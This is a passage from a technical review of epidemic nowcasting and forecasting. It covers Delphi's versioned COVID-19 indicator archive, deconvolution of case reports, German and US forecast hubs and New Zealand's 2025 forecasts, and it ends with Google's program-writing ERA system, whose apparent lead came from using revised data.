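In the flu experiments, the nowcast was one input to a forecast. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Delphi, the Carnegie Mellon group behind the flu nowcasts, used nearly the same quick indicators separately to estimate infections over the previous ten days and to forecast reported cases one to three weeks ahead. Both studies used the same archive of old data versions, so they allow a fairly direct comparison of how useful a signal is for estimating the present and for forecasting.

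### An archive that keeps every version

*An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes the public database that Delphi opened in April 2020. By the end of 2021 it offered more than 170 signals from 12 sources, many of them for individual US counties. Some were official counts of cases and deaths. Others came from medical insurance claims, a maker of rapid tests, phone locations, Google searches, and a Delphi survey run through Facebook that drew about 50,000 responses a day.

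Every record includes its publication date, as Lauer and colleagues recommend. When a figure changes, the archive adds a new record and keeps the old one. Many of the original sources don't keep a convenient record of their revisions, so anyone who downloads their data a year later gets only the latest figures.

An ordinary query returns the newest version of every figure. An "as of" query for a date $s$ returns the newest version that existed on $s$, which is exactly what a forecaster could have used that day. Delphi's *Accessing versioned data* gives an example, the share of doctor visits in Pennsylvania on 1 May 2020 that were for COVID-like illness. As of 7 May, the figure was 2.3%. The ordinary query returns the version of 4 July, which is 5.1%. An adjusted version of the same series shows the early revisions step by step:

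| "As of" date | 7 May | 8 May | 9 May | 10 May | 12 May | 15 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure for 1 May | 2.58% | 3.28% | 3.32% | 3.32% | 3.59% | 3.66% |

Delphi published no new version on 10 May, so a query for that date returns the 9 May version. A forecasting model tested for 7 May 2020 on the July data would start from more than twice the level known at the time.

The archive is still running, and some of its newer signals hardly change. In an example from Delphi's guide to the 2026 version, *Get started with epidatr*, flu accounted for 0.55% of emergency department visits in Pennsylvania in the week ending 7 December 2024. A week later the figure was 0.56%.

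### Why the indicators themselves change

Both COVID-19 studies used the same five indicators:

| Indicator | What it measures | Delay | Later revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed claims | Share of outpatient visits with a confirmed COVID-19 diagnosis, from claims processed by the company Change Healthcare | 3–5 days | Large, regular |
| COVID-like claims | Share of outpatient visits for COVID-like symptoms, from the same company | 3–5 days | Large, regular |
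| Doctor visits | The same share, from other health companies | 3–5 days | Regular, somewhat smaller |
| Survey | Share of people who know someone ill in their community | 1–2 days | Rare |
| Searches | Google searches for loss of smell or taste | At least a week in 2020 | None |

Doctors often file claims weeks after a visit. Reinhart and colleagues found that the first claims-based figures had a median error of over 10% and took about 30 days to come within 5% of their final values.

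Like the flu figure, these percentages can move either way, because the numerator and denominator arrive at different speeds. If a share $a$ of the COVID-19 claims and a share $b$ of all claims have arrived, then

$$\text{published percentage} = \frac{a}{b} \times \text{final percentage}.$$

Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor on one day, 50 of them for COVID-19, so the final figure is 5%. A week later, claims for 400 of those visits have arrived. If 10 of the 400 are for COVID-19, the published figure is 2.5%, and if 30 are, it is 7.5%. In the summer of 2020, the first doctor-visit figures tended to be too high in Arizona and too low in New York.

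The official case counts also changed, and less predictably. On 16 July 2020, the county around San Antonio reported 4,810 backlogged cases from the previous two weeks, which looked like a sudden surge. Delphi's survey, with about 350 responses a day in that county, showed no jump. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani, who led the Delphi group, argue in *Epidemic tracking and forecasting* (2021) that revisions to claims data are systematic enough to model, while corrections to case reports are much harder to predict.

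### Working back from case reports to infections

Jahja, Chin and Tibshirani (2021), in *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections*, estimated how many people were falling ill each day. They counted only infections that would later appear in case reports, which left out people who never took a test. The daily counts gave cases only by date of report, typically 5 to 10 days after the first symptoms. They therefore could not be used to build a reporting triangle, as the norovirus modellers had done with a sample date and a report date for each case.

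Let $n_t$ be the number of people whose symptoms begin on day $t$, and $c_t$ the number of cases reported that day. The expected reports are a blend of earlier days' infections:

$$\mathbb{E}[c_t] = \sum_{k=1}^{45} p_t(k)\, n_{t-k},$$

where $p_t(k)$ is the probability that someone who fell ill on day $t-k$ appears in the reports on day $t$. This kind of blending is called a convolution. *Deconvolution* is the reverse calculation, which recovers the infections from the reports and the delays.

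Suppose half of all cases are reported one day after symptoms begin and half after two days. If 100 people fall ill on Monday, 140 on Tuesday and 200 on Wednesday, there are $0.5 \times 140 + 0.5 \times 100 = 120$ reports on Wednesday and 170 on Thursday. Given Monday's 100, we can work backwards from the reports to get $2 \times 120 - 100 = 140$ cases for Tuesday and $2 \times 170 - 140 = 200$ for Wednesday. But if chance raises Wednesday's reports to 130, the same arithmetic gives 160 for Tuesday and 180 for Wednesday. An error of 10 reports becomes an error of 20 cases that alternates between too high and too low each day, so any practical method has to smooth the result.

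Jahja and colleagues did this in five steps:

1. **Estimate the delays.** They used a CDC file of individual cases, in which 54% of rows had no symptom date and Texas was almost absent. The gaps forced them to use one delay distribution for the whole country, which they consider a weakness. Recent cases also make delays look too short, because someone who fell ill five days ago is in the file only if the report came quickly. They corrected for this by estimating the chance of a long delay from older cases alone.
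2. **Fit an infection curve.** They chose the curve that minimises
$$\sum_t \Big(c_t - \sum_k p_t(k)\, n_{t-k}\Big)^2 + \lambda\, \lVert D^{(4)} n \rVert_1.$$
The first term measures how badly the curve explains the reports. The second penalises abrupt changes of shape ($D^{(4)}$ takes fourth differences), and a larger $\lambda$ gives a smoother curve.
3. **Steady the end of the curve.** Few of the latest infections have reached the reports, so the last days of the curve swing wildly. Jahja and colleagues forced the final three points onto a straight line and added a penalty on day-to-day changes that grows stronger towards the present.
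4. **Translate each indicator into infections.** For each place, they regressed the last 45 days of estimated infections on the indicator and applied the fitted line to its newest values. They refitted it for every nowcast date, so the scale could differ between places and change over time. A sixth estimate used no outside data and predicted each day from the three before it.
5. **Average the available estimates.** They call this sensor fusion.

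### The last ten days

They tested the method on every date from 1 October 2020 to 1 June 2021, for the 50 states and the 200 largest counties, estimating infections on each of the ten days before the nowcast date. They compared these estimates with the infection curve that the same kind of deconvolution produced from data as of 30 August 2021. To limit overfitting, they chose the smoothing method using every tenth date and used the other dates for the final comparison.

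| Days before the nowcast date | What was available | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Survey and the three-day autoregression | The case reports could not give an estimate |
| 2–3 | The same, plus deconvolution | The average |
| 4–6 | The same, plus claims | The average |
| 7 | Everything | About equal |
| 8–10 | Everything | Deconvolution alone |

Deconvolution could not give an estimate for the previous day, because case counts were published a day late and the model assumed at least one more day between symptoms and report. For two to six days back, every indicator did better than deconvolution. By about a week back, enough infections had appeared in the case reports that the indicators were no longer needed. The median delay was 8 days in mid-November 2020 and shortened after that, so the indicators stopped being needed roughly when half of a day's cases had been reported.

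The indicators account for only part of the improvement, since the autoregression, which used no outside data, also beat deconvolution in the last few days. The average beat the autoregression, so the indicators helped, but Jahja and colleagues report that the extra smoothing in step 3 improved accuracy more than the indicators did. The simple average was usually at least as good as four more elaborate ways of combining the estimates, and it was rarely the best method on any given day but never the worst.

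The reference curve is also an estimate. If the national delay distribution was wrong for some state, the nowcast and the reference were probably wrong in the same direction, and the score would not reflect that error. Jahja and colleagues also tested with some data that would not yet have been available, because they used rows of CDC's case file up to each nowcast date, and CDC released that file only once a month.

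Shen, Rumack and colleagues (2025), in *Nowcasting reported covid-19 hospitalizations using de-identified, aggregated medical insurance claims data*, compared their estimates with actual counts of COVID-19 admissions. They simulated hospitals reporting admissions only on the first of each month from April to November 2021, and estimated the days in between from insurance claims. The typical error was about 0.4 admissions per 100,000 people, and the claims explained about 75% of the variation.

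Their model used claims figures that were 6, 13 and 20 days old instead of the newest one. The newest figure was based on too few claims, so it followed admissions on the target day less closely than the six-day-old figure did. An older signal can therefore be more useful than one from the target day, if more of its data has come in.

### The same indicators one to three weeks ahead

McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, forecast reported cases with a deliberately simple model. They divided the US into 306 hospital referral regions, groups of counties that rely on the same major hospitals. Let $Y_t$ be a region's average daily cases per 100,000 people over the seven days ending on day $t$, and $X_t$ the value of one indicator. The forecast for $a$ days ahead is

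$$Q_\tau(Y_{t+a}) = \alpha + \sum_{j=0}^{2} \beta_j\, Y_{t-7j} + \sum_{j=0}^{2} \gamma_j\, X_{t-7j}.$$

$Q_\tau$ is a quantile, the value that the outcome should fall below with probability $\tau$. The model has separate coefficients for each of seven quantiles and for each $a$ from 7 to 21. The quantiles form the forecast ranges. The version without an indicator drops the $X$ terms and predicts from cases today, one week ago and two weeks ago.

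The smallest horizon, $a = 7$, covers the next seven days, so every target was in the future. McDonald and colleagues made forecasts for every day from 9 June to 31 December 2020. They refitted the models each day on the latest 21 days of data from all regions, using "as of" versions of everything except the searches. As in the tests of Google searches, the difference between the scores with and without the indicator measures what it added.

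All of the models beat the persistence baseline. The best had a WIS about 20% lower than the baseline's at the shortest horizons and about 10% lower at three weeks. Much of that improvement came from the case history, so the indicators themselves contributed less than these figures suggest. Confirmed claims and doctor visits helped most at the shorter horizons, and the survey helped most at the longest. The COVID-like claims added almost nothing. Replacing the indicators with random noise removed their gains, so the gains did not come merely from giving the model more inputs.

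McDonald and colleagues also predicted hotspots, meaning regions where cases would rise by at least 25% in a week. About 27% of the region-days in the test were hotspots. They scored the predictions by the area under the curve, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen hotspot above a randomly chosen non-hotspot (0.5 for random guessing). The indicators improved these predictions too, and again helped less at longer horizons. For hotspots, the COVID-like claims were among the most useful indicators, perhaps because erratic revisions distort a predicted probability less than a predicted level.

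Reporting delays may explain some of the fading, because a forecast of next week's reports is partly a nowcast, as in the norovirus example. The median delay in mid-November 2020 was 8 days, so most of the cases reported over the following week were people who already had symptoms on the forecast date. This was true of fewer than half of the cases reported in the second week, and of even fewer in the third.

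### Rising, flat and falling cases

The indicators helped most when cases were flat or falling. When cases were rising, all of the forecasts got worse, usually because they were too low, and adding COVID-like claims or doctor visits often made them less accurate than forecasts from case history alone. McDonald and colleagues found that the indicators led cases more clearly in flat and falling periods than in rising ones. The indicators gave the least warning at the start of a wave, when an early signal would be most useful to a hospital.

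Searches for loss of smell or taste were the exception, the only indicator that improved the average forecast in rising periods. They were also the only indicator without true historical versions. Google did not publish the data until September 2020, and released them at least a week late through the end of that year. McDonald and colleagues treated them as available on the same day because Google could in principle release them that fast. The result shows what prompt search data could have added, but forecasters in 2020 did not have such data. To protect privacy, Google also withheld the figures for about two-thirds of the regions on average, and the model counted those as zero.

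The gains were less clear for whole states. McDonald and colleagues suggest this is because state case counts are less noisy, so case history already predicts them better and an indicator can add less.

### What finalised data did to the results

McDonald and colleagues repeated the experiments with finalised data for both fitting and forecasting. The scores improved by up to 10%, which is large compared with the total advantage over the baseline of 10% to 20%. Finalised inputs had inflated the scores of flu forecasts in much the same way.

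Testing on finalised data also did not show which of two similar indicators would work better in real time. COVID-like claims and doctor visits measure the same thing with data from different companies. On finalised data they performed almost equally well, and both were clearly better than case history alone. In real time, doctor visits kept their advantage over case history, but COVID-like claims lost theirs because their early figures were revised more.

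### Forecasting the revisions

If revisions are regular, a model can predict them before anyone uses the indicator. McDonald and colleagues expected this to improve the claims-based forecasts but did not try it. *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* (Tang, Rumack and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, Delphi-RF, which handles percentages as well as counts. The paper compares it with epinowcast and NobBS, which were designed for counts.

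Tang and colleagues' model predicts quantiles of the final figure from the latest seven-day average, the day of the week, the time of the month, and how much the figures for one day and one week earlier have changed. It works on logarithms, so for a percentage it subtracts the logarithm of the denominator from that of the numerator. They treated a figure as final after 60 days for claims, 45 for rapid tests and 14 for cases in Massachusetts. Waiting longer gives a more accurate target but means training the model on older revisions.

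The table shows the approximate error of the earliest figures. The corrected errors are ranges because Tang and colleagues trained the model on either 180 or 365 days of data.

| Series | Error as first published | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims for COVID-19 | 57% | 15–17% |
| Share of rapid tests that were positive | 14% | 6–7% |
| Cases in Massachusetts | 1,189% | 13–16% |

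The error in the third row is so large because the measure treats underestimates and overestimates by the same factor equally. A first figure that is a thirteenth of the final one counts as off by a factor of 13, or about 1,200%. The comparison somewhat favors the model because it scores a range of predictions against a single uncorrected number. Correction helped less as the figures aged. For the number of COVID-19 claims, the error two weeks after the visits was still about 20% without correction and 11–13% with it.

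Delphi-RF was about as accurate as epinowcast on daily COVID-19 counts and more accurate than NobBS. For claims in one state on one date, Delphi-RF took 24 seconds to train and under one second to make a prediction, while epinowcast took about 40 minutes. This speed matters for a group that corrects many signals in 50 states every day.

The model did worst during the Omicron wave, from November 2021 to February 2022, when revisions stopped following the earlier pattern. For claims, its most recent complete examples were 60 days old, so it was still correcting for autumn reporting patterns. At other times, the error a week after the event was usually below 15%.

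Tang and colleagues scored the corrected indicators, but not case forecasts made from them. The COVID-like claims indicator added nothing to forecasts in real time but clearly improved them once its figures were final, which suggests how much correction could help. A correction that leaves an error of around 15% would probably recover only some of that improvement, and less at the start of an unusual wave.

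### The same signal for today and for two weeks ahead

| Signal | The last few days | One to three weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Gave an estimate for yesterday; beat deconvolution up to 6 days back | Improved forecasts, even at three weeks |
| Confirmed claims and doctor visits | No usable value for the last three days; beat deconvolution 4–6 days back | Largest gains at the shorter horizons, fading later |
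| COVID-like claims | The same | Almost no gain in level forecasts; a clear gain for hotspots |
| Searches | Left out of the main comparison because many places had no data | Helped when cases were rising, if Google had released them at once |

The sizes of the gains are not comparable. Jahja and colleagues estimated infections by the day symptoms began and measured the absolute error, while McDonald and colleagues predicted cases by the day of report and used the weighted interval score. The study periods overlap by only three months, and the places differ.

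The two studies also compared the indicators with very different baselines. In the estimates for the day before yesterday, the case reports include only people whose report came within a day of their first symptoms, so even a rough outside signal helps. In the forecasts for two weeks ahead, the baseline is an extrapolation of three weekly case averages, which already captures the current level and trend. An indicator that mostly measures the current level can add only a little to it. This fits the flu results, in which knowing the missing week helped the nearest forecasts most.

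Jahja and colleagues propose a test that would connect nowcasting with forecasting. It would run the estimated infections forward through the reporting delays and compare the result with the cases that agencies later report. This would score the nowcast and show how many days ahead it can forecast cases. They left the test for later work because it needs a range around each infection estimate, and their method gives only single numbers.

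## Forecast hubs in Germany and the United States: one submission, several horizons

The Delphi studies estimated recent infections and future cases in two separate exercises. Public forecasting projects now often do both together. In a *forecast hub*, many teams submit predictions in one format on the same day each week, and each submission covers several weeks, some past or current and some future. The hub stores every file with its date, so nobody can change a prediction once the outcome is known. It combines the predictions into an average, known as an *ensemble*.

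Germany's hub distinguishes nowcasts from forecasts by whether any official reports exist for the week, while CDC's FluSight distinguishes them by the calendar.

### Two numbering systems for the same weeks

Germany's RESPINOW Hub started in autumn 2024. *Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations* (Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle, 2026) describes the hub's design and a test on the 2023–24 season. SARI, or severe acute respiratory infection, covers hospital patients with flu, pneumonia and similar diagnoses, whichever germ caused them. About 70 hospitals report these cases to the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, which publishes a national estimate every Thursday.

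In the German numbering, horizon 0 is the week that ended on the Sunday before the Thursday release. That release contains about 75% of the week's final count, and the count hardly changes once three more weeks have passed. The hub calls its estimates for horizons −3 to 0 nowcasts and those for horizons 1 to 4 forecasts. Horizon 1 is the week in progress, and it counts as a forecast because no hospital figures for it exist yet.

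In the US, *FluSight 2025-2026*, CDC's rules for last season's contest, sets a deadline of 11 p.m. Eastern time every Wednesday. Each submission's *reference date* is the following Saturday, the last day of the current week. The target week for horizon $h$ ends $7h$ days after the reference date, so the current week is horizon 0. For a submission on Wednesday 11 February 2026, the reference date was 14 February, the target week for horizon −1 had ended on 7 February, and the one for horizon 3 ended on 7 March. The public page for that date, CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026), showed only the current week and the next two.

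| Target week | German hub (Thursday) | FluSight (Wednesday) |
|---|---|---|
| Last complete week | 0, nowcast | −1, optional and unscored |
| Week in progress | 1, forecast | 0, scored |
| Next week | 2, forecast | 1, scored |
| The week after that | 3, forecast | 2, scored |
| One week later still | 4, forecast | 3, scored |

A German "1 week ahead" forecast is the same task as a FluSight forecast for horizon 0, so anyone comparing the two hubs' scores has to shift one hub's horizons by a week. CDC numbers horizons from the issue date. Official figures now arrive sooner than they did in the 2010s, so the last published week is one week behind the current one instead of two. CDC's COVID-19 hub numbers its weeks the same way, according to its rules in *covid19 forecast hub*.

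### What US teams have by Wednesday night

CDC chose Wednesday because it releases hospital admissions for the previous week that day. Around midday it also gives teams the share of emergency department visits due to flu, two days before it publishes the figures. Both series end on the previous Saturday, so a team that wants information from Sunday to Wednesday of the current week has to find its own proxy signals.

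FluSight doesn't score horizon −1, since the official figure comes out on the day of the deadline, but that figure is provisional. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), issued on 2 December, lists 33 states where fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete data for the latest week, and the national share was also below 80%. Delphi's *season summary 2025 presentation* (2025) lists Washington DC, Arizona, Minnesota, Missouri and Hawaii among the places with the largest revisions. Teams still benefit from a good backcast, because it improves the starting point of the forecasts that CDC scores.

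One of the optional targets makes this explicit. Teams can give probabilities that the admission rate will show a large increase, an increase, no real change, a decrease or a large decrease. If $t$ is the reference date and $y$ the final admission rate for the week ending on a given date, the change is

$$y_{t+7h} - y_{t-7}.$$

The formula in the rules subtracts $y_t$, which would make the change at horizon 0 always zero, but the accompanying text describes subtracting the rate for the week before. The target week's rate and the rate subtracted from it are both final values from the end of the season. Suppose the latest published rate is 2.0 per 100,000 and a team correctly predicts 2.5 for the target week. The rise appears to be 0.5, but if CDC later revises the 2.0 to 2.4, the rise is only 0.1. The team could predict the target week perfectly and still pick the wrong category because it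 relied on the unrevised rate for the earlier week.

### The German nowcasting step

Earlier hubs often avoided incomplete weeks by counting cases by date of report or by dropping the newest data. The German hub runs one nowcasting model centrally and gives its output to all forecasters, so teams don't need to build their own corrections or manage old data versions.

The model uses the chain ladder method from the norovirus section. It estimates the delays from the last 15 weeks of releases and the width of its range from 15 earlier nowcasts, so it needs 30 weeks of saved data versions.

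To carry the nowcast's uncertainty into the forecasts, Wolffram and colleagues use a procedure similar to that of Brooks and colleagues:

1. They take 39 evenly spaced quantiles of the nowcast for each of the four incomplete weeks.
2. They join the lowest values into one possible history, the second-lowest into another, and so on, which gives 39 histories.
3. They run the forecasting model once from each history.
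4. They average the 39 resulting probability distributions.

Joining the values this way assumes that if one week's nowcast is too low, the others are too. Wolffram and colleagues tested this assumption by joining the values at random instead, and the scores barely changed. Only the newest week needs a large correction, so it matters little which values from the other weeks it is joined with.

The test included three forecasting models. The first, hhh4, is a time-series model with seasonal terms. LightGBM adds up many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones, and TSMixer is a small neural network. The ensemble averaged the three models' quantiles.

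### How an error in the newest week spreads

The hhh4 model shows how an error spreads. Its expected count for week $t$ is

$$\lambda_t = \nu_t + \phi_t \sum_{d} w_d X_{t-d},$$

where $X_{t-d}$ is the count $d$ weeks earlier, the weights $w_d$ shrink with each week further back, and $\nu_t$ and $\phi_t$ vary with the season. Take invented values of $\phi = 1$ and weights of 0.7, 0.21, 0.063 and so on. If the newest count is 750 when the true figure is 1,000, next week's forecast is $0.7 \times 250 = 175$ too low. The following week's forecast uses both the wrong count and the wrong forecast, so it is $0.7 \times 175 + 0.21 \times 250 = 175$ too low again. The error stays at 175 for as long as $\phi$ is 1. It fades if $\phi$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, as it may be when an epidemic is rising.

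A model that projects the latest growth rate does worse. Suppose the week before had 900 admissions. The true rise from 900 to 1,000 projects to 1,111 for next week, but with the incomplete count the series seems to fall from 900 to 750, which projects to 625. In such a model, an error by a factor of $c$ in the newest count becomes an error by a factor of $c^{h+1}$ after $h$ weeks. A nowcast that is 5% too high therefore makes the forecast 10% too high after one week and 28% after four. None of the German models is this crude, and their seasonal terms limit the error.

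Wolffram and colleagues measured the effect by running each forecasting model with four versions of the recent weeks: uncorrected counts, counts without the newest week, the nowcast, and the final figures, which were not yet available at the time. Forecasts were better with the nowcast than with the uncorrected counts or the shortened series, mostly at short horizons. But for hhh4, dropping the newest week was slightly better at horizons 3 and 4.

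Forecasts that started from the final figures were hardly better than those that started from the nowcast. The final figures improved hhh4 but made LightGBM and TSMixer slightly worse at some horizons. Wolffram and colleagues suggest that starting from the nowcast's range of values widened these two models' forecasts, which had been too narrow. So once a simple nowcast had filled in the missing reports, most of the remaining error came from predicting the future weeks. In the Los Alamos flu experiment, a perfect value for the missing week had helped about twice as much as a search-based estimate. The German nowcasts were easier to make, because three-quarters of the count had already arrived.

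The nowcasts for age groups had more problems. Old data versions existed only for the national total, so the model applied the national reporting delays to every group, although delays in German COVID-19 data had differed by age. The resulting ranges for horizons −1 and 0 were much too narrow. The age-group forecasts from LightGBM, and to a lesser extent TSMixer, were also too narrow. Wolffram and colleagues attribute this partly to the nowcasts the forecasts started from.

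### Scores by horizon, 2023–24

For national admissions, the average WIS got worse with each additional week ahead. The ensemble had the best WIS at all four horizons, though its lead over LightGBM and hhh4 was small at the shorter horizons. All the models beat both baselines, except TSMixer at horizon 1.

Wolffram and colleagues also report rank graduation accuracy, which is 1 if a model puts the weeks in exactly the right order from fewest admissions to most.

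| Horizon | Ensemble | hhh4 | LightGBM | TSMixer | Persistence baseline | Historical average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.964 | 0.956 |
| 2 | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.940 | 0.960 |
| 3 | 0.951 | 0.948 | 0.935 | 0.923 | 0.912 | 0.962 |
| 4 | 0.951 | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.920 | 0.883 | 0.966 |

By this measure, the historical average was the best method at horizons 3 and 4. It does well because winter weeks nearly always have more admissions than summer weeks. Its scores differ between horizons only because each horizon covers a slightly different set of weeks. The measure does not reflect how many admissions there are, much as correlation did not for Google Flu Trends. The ensemble's WIS was significantly better than the historical average's at every horizon.

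The ensemble's advantage over the persistence baseline was less certain. Most differences in WIS between the models and this baseline were not statistically significant. With one season of national data, a test would detect only large differences.

The season also had two peaks close together, which had not happened in any earlier year of the data. In the first weeks of 2024 the ensemble predicted that the peak had passed, but a second, higher one followed. LightGBM and TSMixer similarly kept predicting a fall to the usual level for people aged 15 to 34, whose admissions stayed high through spring and summer. The simpler hhh4 adapted better, but it was too slow to predict the steep national decline after the second peak.

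Wolffram and colleagues tried adding visits to general practitioners for respiratory infections as an input, because these visits sometimes rise slightly before hospital admissions. LightGBM's scores stayed practically the same, and TSMixer's got much worse.

### The 2024–25 season, in real time

The 2023–24 test was retrospective. Wolffram and colleagues used the data as they stood at the time, but they warn that knowledge of the season may still have influenced how they built the models. To avoid this in the next season, they registered their evaluation plan in advance and collected the predictions as the winter went on. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, November 2026) reports the results.

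The hub covered four indicators. Eight models in total predicted the two main indicators, visits to general practitioners for acute respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe ones. Confirmed flu cases and confirmed RSV cases each had one forecasting model. The agencies revised all four series after publication, so every forecasting model used a nowcasting step.

The nowcasts were good overall, but some models' estimates were too high in early January, after the Christmas break. This is probably because the models learned reporting delays from recent weeks, when reports arrived late over the holidays, and expected those delays to continue. Suppose the first release normally includes 75% of a week's cases but included only 50% in two holiday weeks. A model that uses the last five weeks, including those two and all with similar totals, would estimate the share at 65%, and its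 nowcast for a normal January week would be 15% too high. With a 15-week window, it would be 5% too high. Any forecast that started from that nowcast would carry the error forward.

The forecast ranges were about the right width, and most models beat the simple benchmarks. Most of the differences from the persistence baseline were statistically significant once the evaluation included the separate age groups, which added many more predictions. However, the forecasts did badly at the peak, where many models predicted too flat a curve and too early a turn. For severe cases, they predicted that admissions would fall from late January, but the real turn came in mid-February.

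Part of the flatness may come from uncertainty about timing. Suppose two curves are equally likely. Both peak at 100, one of them a week after the other:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early peak | 70 | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Late peak | 50 | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| Average | 60 | 85 | 85 | 60 |

The average never goes above 85, although a peak of 100 is certain. FluSight now deals with this by letting teams submit 100 simulated curves, each connected from week to week, so anyone can read the likely height of the peak from the individual curves. Averaging cannot explain the early turn, though. The models made the same mistake in both winters, which suggests they relied too much on the timing of earlier seasons.

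The ensemble was among the best methods in 2024–25 but did not consistently beat the individual models, as it had in the retrospective test.

### FluSight in 2025–26

CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), published on 30 September, covers last winter's hospital forecasts. Thirty-four teams submitted forecasts from 53 models, and CDC scored the 39 models that had submitted at least 75% of the possible predictions. The ensemble, a median of the submitted models, ranked 7th and was one of 12 models that consistently beat the baseline in all jurisdictions.

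CDC's main measure is the WIS relative to a baseline that carries forward the previous week's admissions. The German persistence baseline is harder to beat because it carries forward the nowcast, which corrects for late reports, instead of the published figure. If it carried forward the first published figure, it would start about 25% too low every week, and any model with a decent nowcast would look good by comparison. Scores relative to the two baselines are therefore not comparable.

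In earlier seasons, *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) found that 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second. The ensemble ranked 2nd and then 5th. The number of models that beat the baseline depends partly on the season, because the baseline repeats last week's figure, which works well in a flat season. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that no type of model was consistently the best, while the ensemble was regularly near the top. A health official choosing a forecast in November can't know which models will beat the ensemble by May, so the ensemble is still a sensible choice.

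The ensemble failed around the peak, the most important point of the season. National admissions began rising in mid-November and peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December 2025. The ensemble's 50% and 95% ranges both missed the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January. Under the contest's calendar, a team that submitted on Wednesday 17 December had admissions data up to 13 December and was forecasting the peak week at horizon 1.

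Average scores can hide such failures. The season had about 27 weekly submissions, so a 95% range that misses the outcome in two of them still covers 93%, which is close to the target. But those two misses may be in the weeks when hospitals most needed a warning.

Flu also came unusually early to northern countries that winter. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* attributes this to a new H3N2 flu variant, subclade K. Models that learned the usual timing from past winters would have had trouble with an early peak, as the German models did with a late one.

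The current season's forecasts are still very uncertain two weeks ahead. On 2 December 2026, CDC combined 53 forecasts from 43 groups and predicted between 14,200 and 53,300 admissions for the week ending 19 December, a range whose upper end is nearly four times its lower end.

### CDC's new forecasting site

In early October 2026, CDC launched a separate forecasting website for respiratory viruses, with local flu forecasts. According to WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026), the tool uses "epidemic trend estimates". The agency told the station that the tool identifies state peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches, and community peaks up to a week and a half earlier.

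The station's report does not name the data behind the trend estimates or the dates the site predicts, so it is hard to say what "earlier" means. The tool is a faster nowcast if officials now recognise a peak one week after it happens instead of four. It is a forecast if it gives the date of the peak two weeks ahead, and a much better one than the ensemble produced last December. A prospective test would have to record the day of each announcement and compare it with the date of the peak in the final data.

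### New Zealand: forecasts without a correction for late reports

New Zealand had no real-time modelling of seasonal respiratory disease before 2025. In the winter of 2025, an Australian and New Zealand research group sent health officials 15 weekly reports, from 6 June to 3 October. One model estimated the level and growth of each disease up to the last day of data, and a second model produced forecasts for the next 28 days.

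Neither model corrected for late reports. The group had only the final figures for earlier seasons, not the figures available at the time, so it couldn't estimate how much new counts would change.

COVID-19 case counts for the newest week usually rose in the following update, so the real-time estimates were too low at the end of the curve and made the epidemic seem to be shrinking too fast. The underestimate was largest around late July, when growth picked up briefly while the reports showed a quick decline. The researchers fitted the same model to the final counts up to the same dates and confirmed that the revisions had biased the estimates downward.

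By contrast, most of the real-time estimates of COVID-19 hospital admissions were too high. The health agency added some admissions late, but it also reclassified others as unrelated to COVID-19, sometimes revising the same day's figure several times. Only scaling up recent counts, as the norovirus models did, would have made these estimates worse. The flu and RSV figures, which came from four Auckland hospitals, changed little, and their estimates were closer to the final figures. The largest errors came near the peaks, when reported admissions were still rising.

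The researchers scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which the WIS approximates for predictions given as ranges. They calculated it on logarithms, so it measures relative error. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Average score | Outcomes inside the 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases | 0.25 | 99.5% |
| COVID-19 admissions | 0.39 | 97.7% |
| Flu admissions | 0.45 | 99.6% |
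| RSV admissions | 0.32 | 98.2% |

The forecast ranges were too wide for all four, and for most of them the error grew as the forecasts reached further beyond the last data. The evaluation covers 20 weekly starting dates from 4 May, but the reports included the forecasts only from 1 August, so officials did not see the earlier ones.

The forecasting model assumes that the current trend continues and gradually levels off, so it can't predict a change in trend before it appears in the data. It was slow to predict the rise in COVID-19 at the start of the season. If late reports also hide the most recent growth, the model predicts a rise even later. The group has 15 saved rounds of data from 2025 and plans to use them to estimate how much the next season's figures will be revised.

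## Google's AI-written COVID-19 forecasts and the revised data they used

Forecast hubs keep every submission, so anyone with a new model can compare it with expert forecasts from a past season. The comparison is fair only if the new model uses the figures the hub teams had at the time. In one such comparison, a Google system that writes its own forecasting programs beat CDC's COVID-19 ensemble by 11%. A re-analysis attributed almost all of that lead to the system's use of revised figures, which the hub teams did not have.

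### A search through programs

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in May 2026) describes the system, which Google calls Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). The user supplies a problem, data and a way to score programs numerically. A large language model writes a program, a computer runs and scores it, and the model rewrites it to try to improve the score. For COVID-19, each program took a table of past hospital admissions and returned predictions, which were scored with the WIS.

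A loop that only ever rewrites the latest program can get stuck. ERA keeps every program in a tree, where each one branches off from the program it was rewritten from, and it can go back to any of them. The next program to rewrite is the one with the highest value of

$$r(u) + \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+V(u)}.$$

Here $r(u)$ is a score for how program $u$ ranks among the $n$ programs so far, $V(u)$ is one plus the number of programs descended from $u$, and $N$ is the sum of $V$ over the whole tree. The second term favours programs that ERA has explored little.

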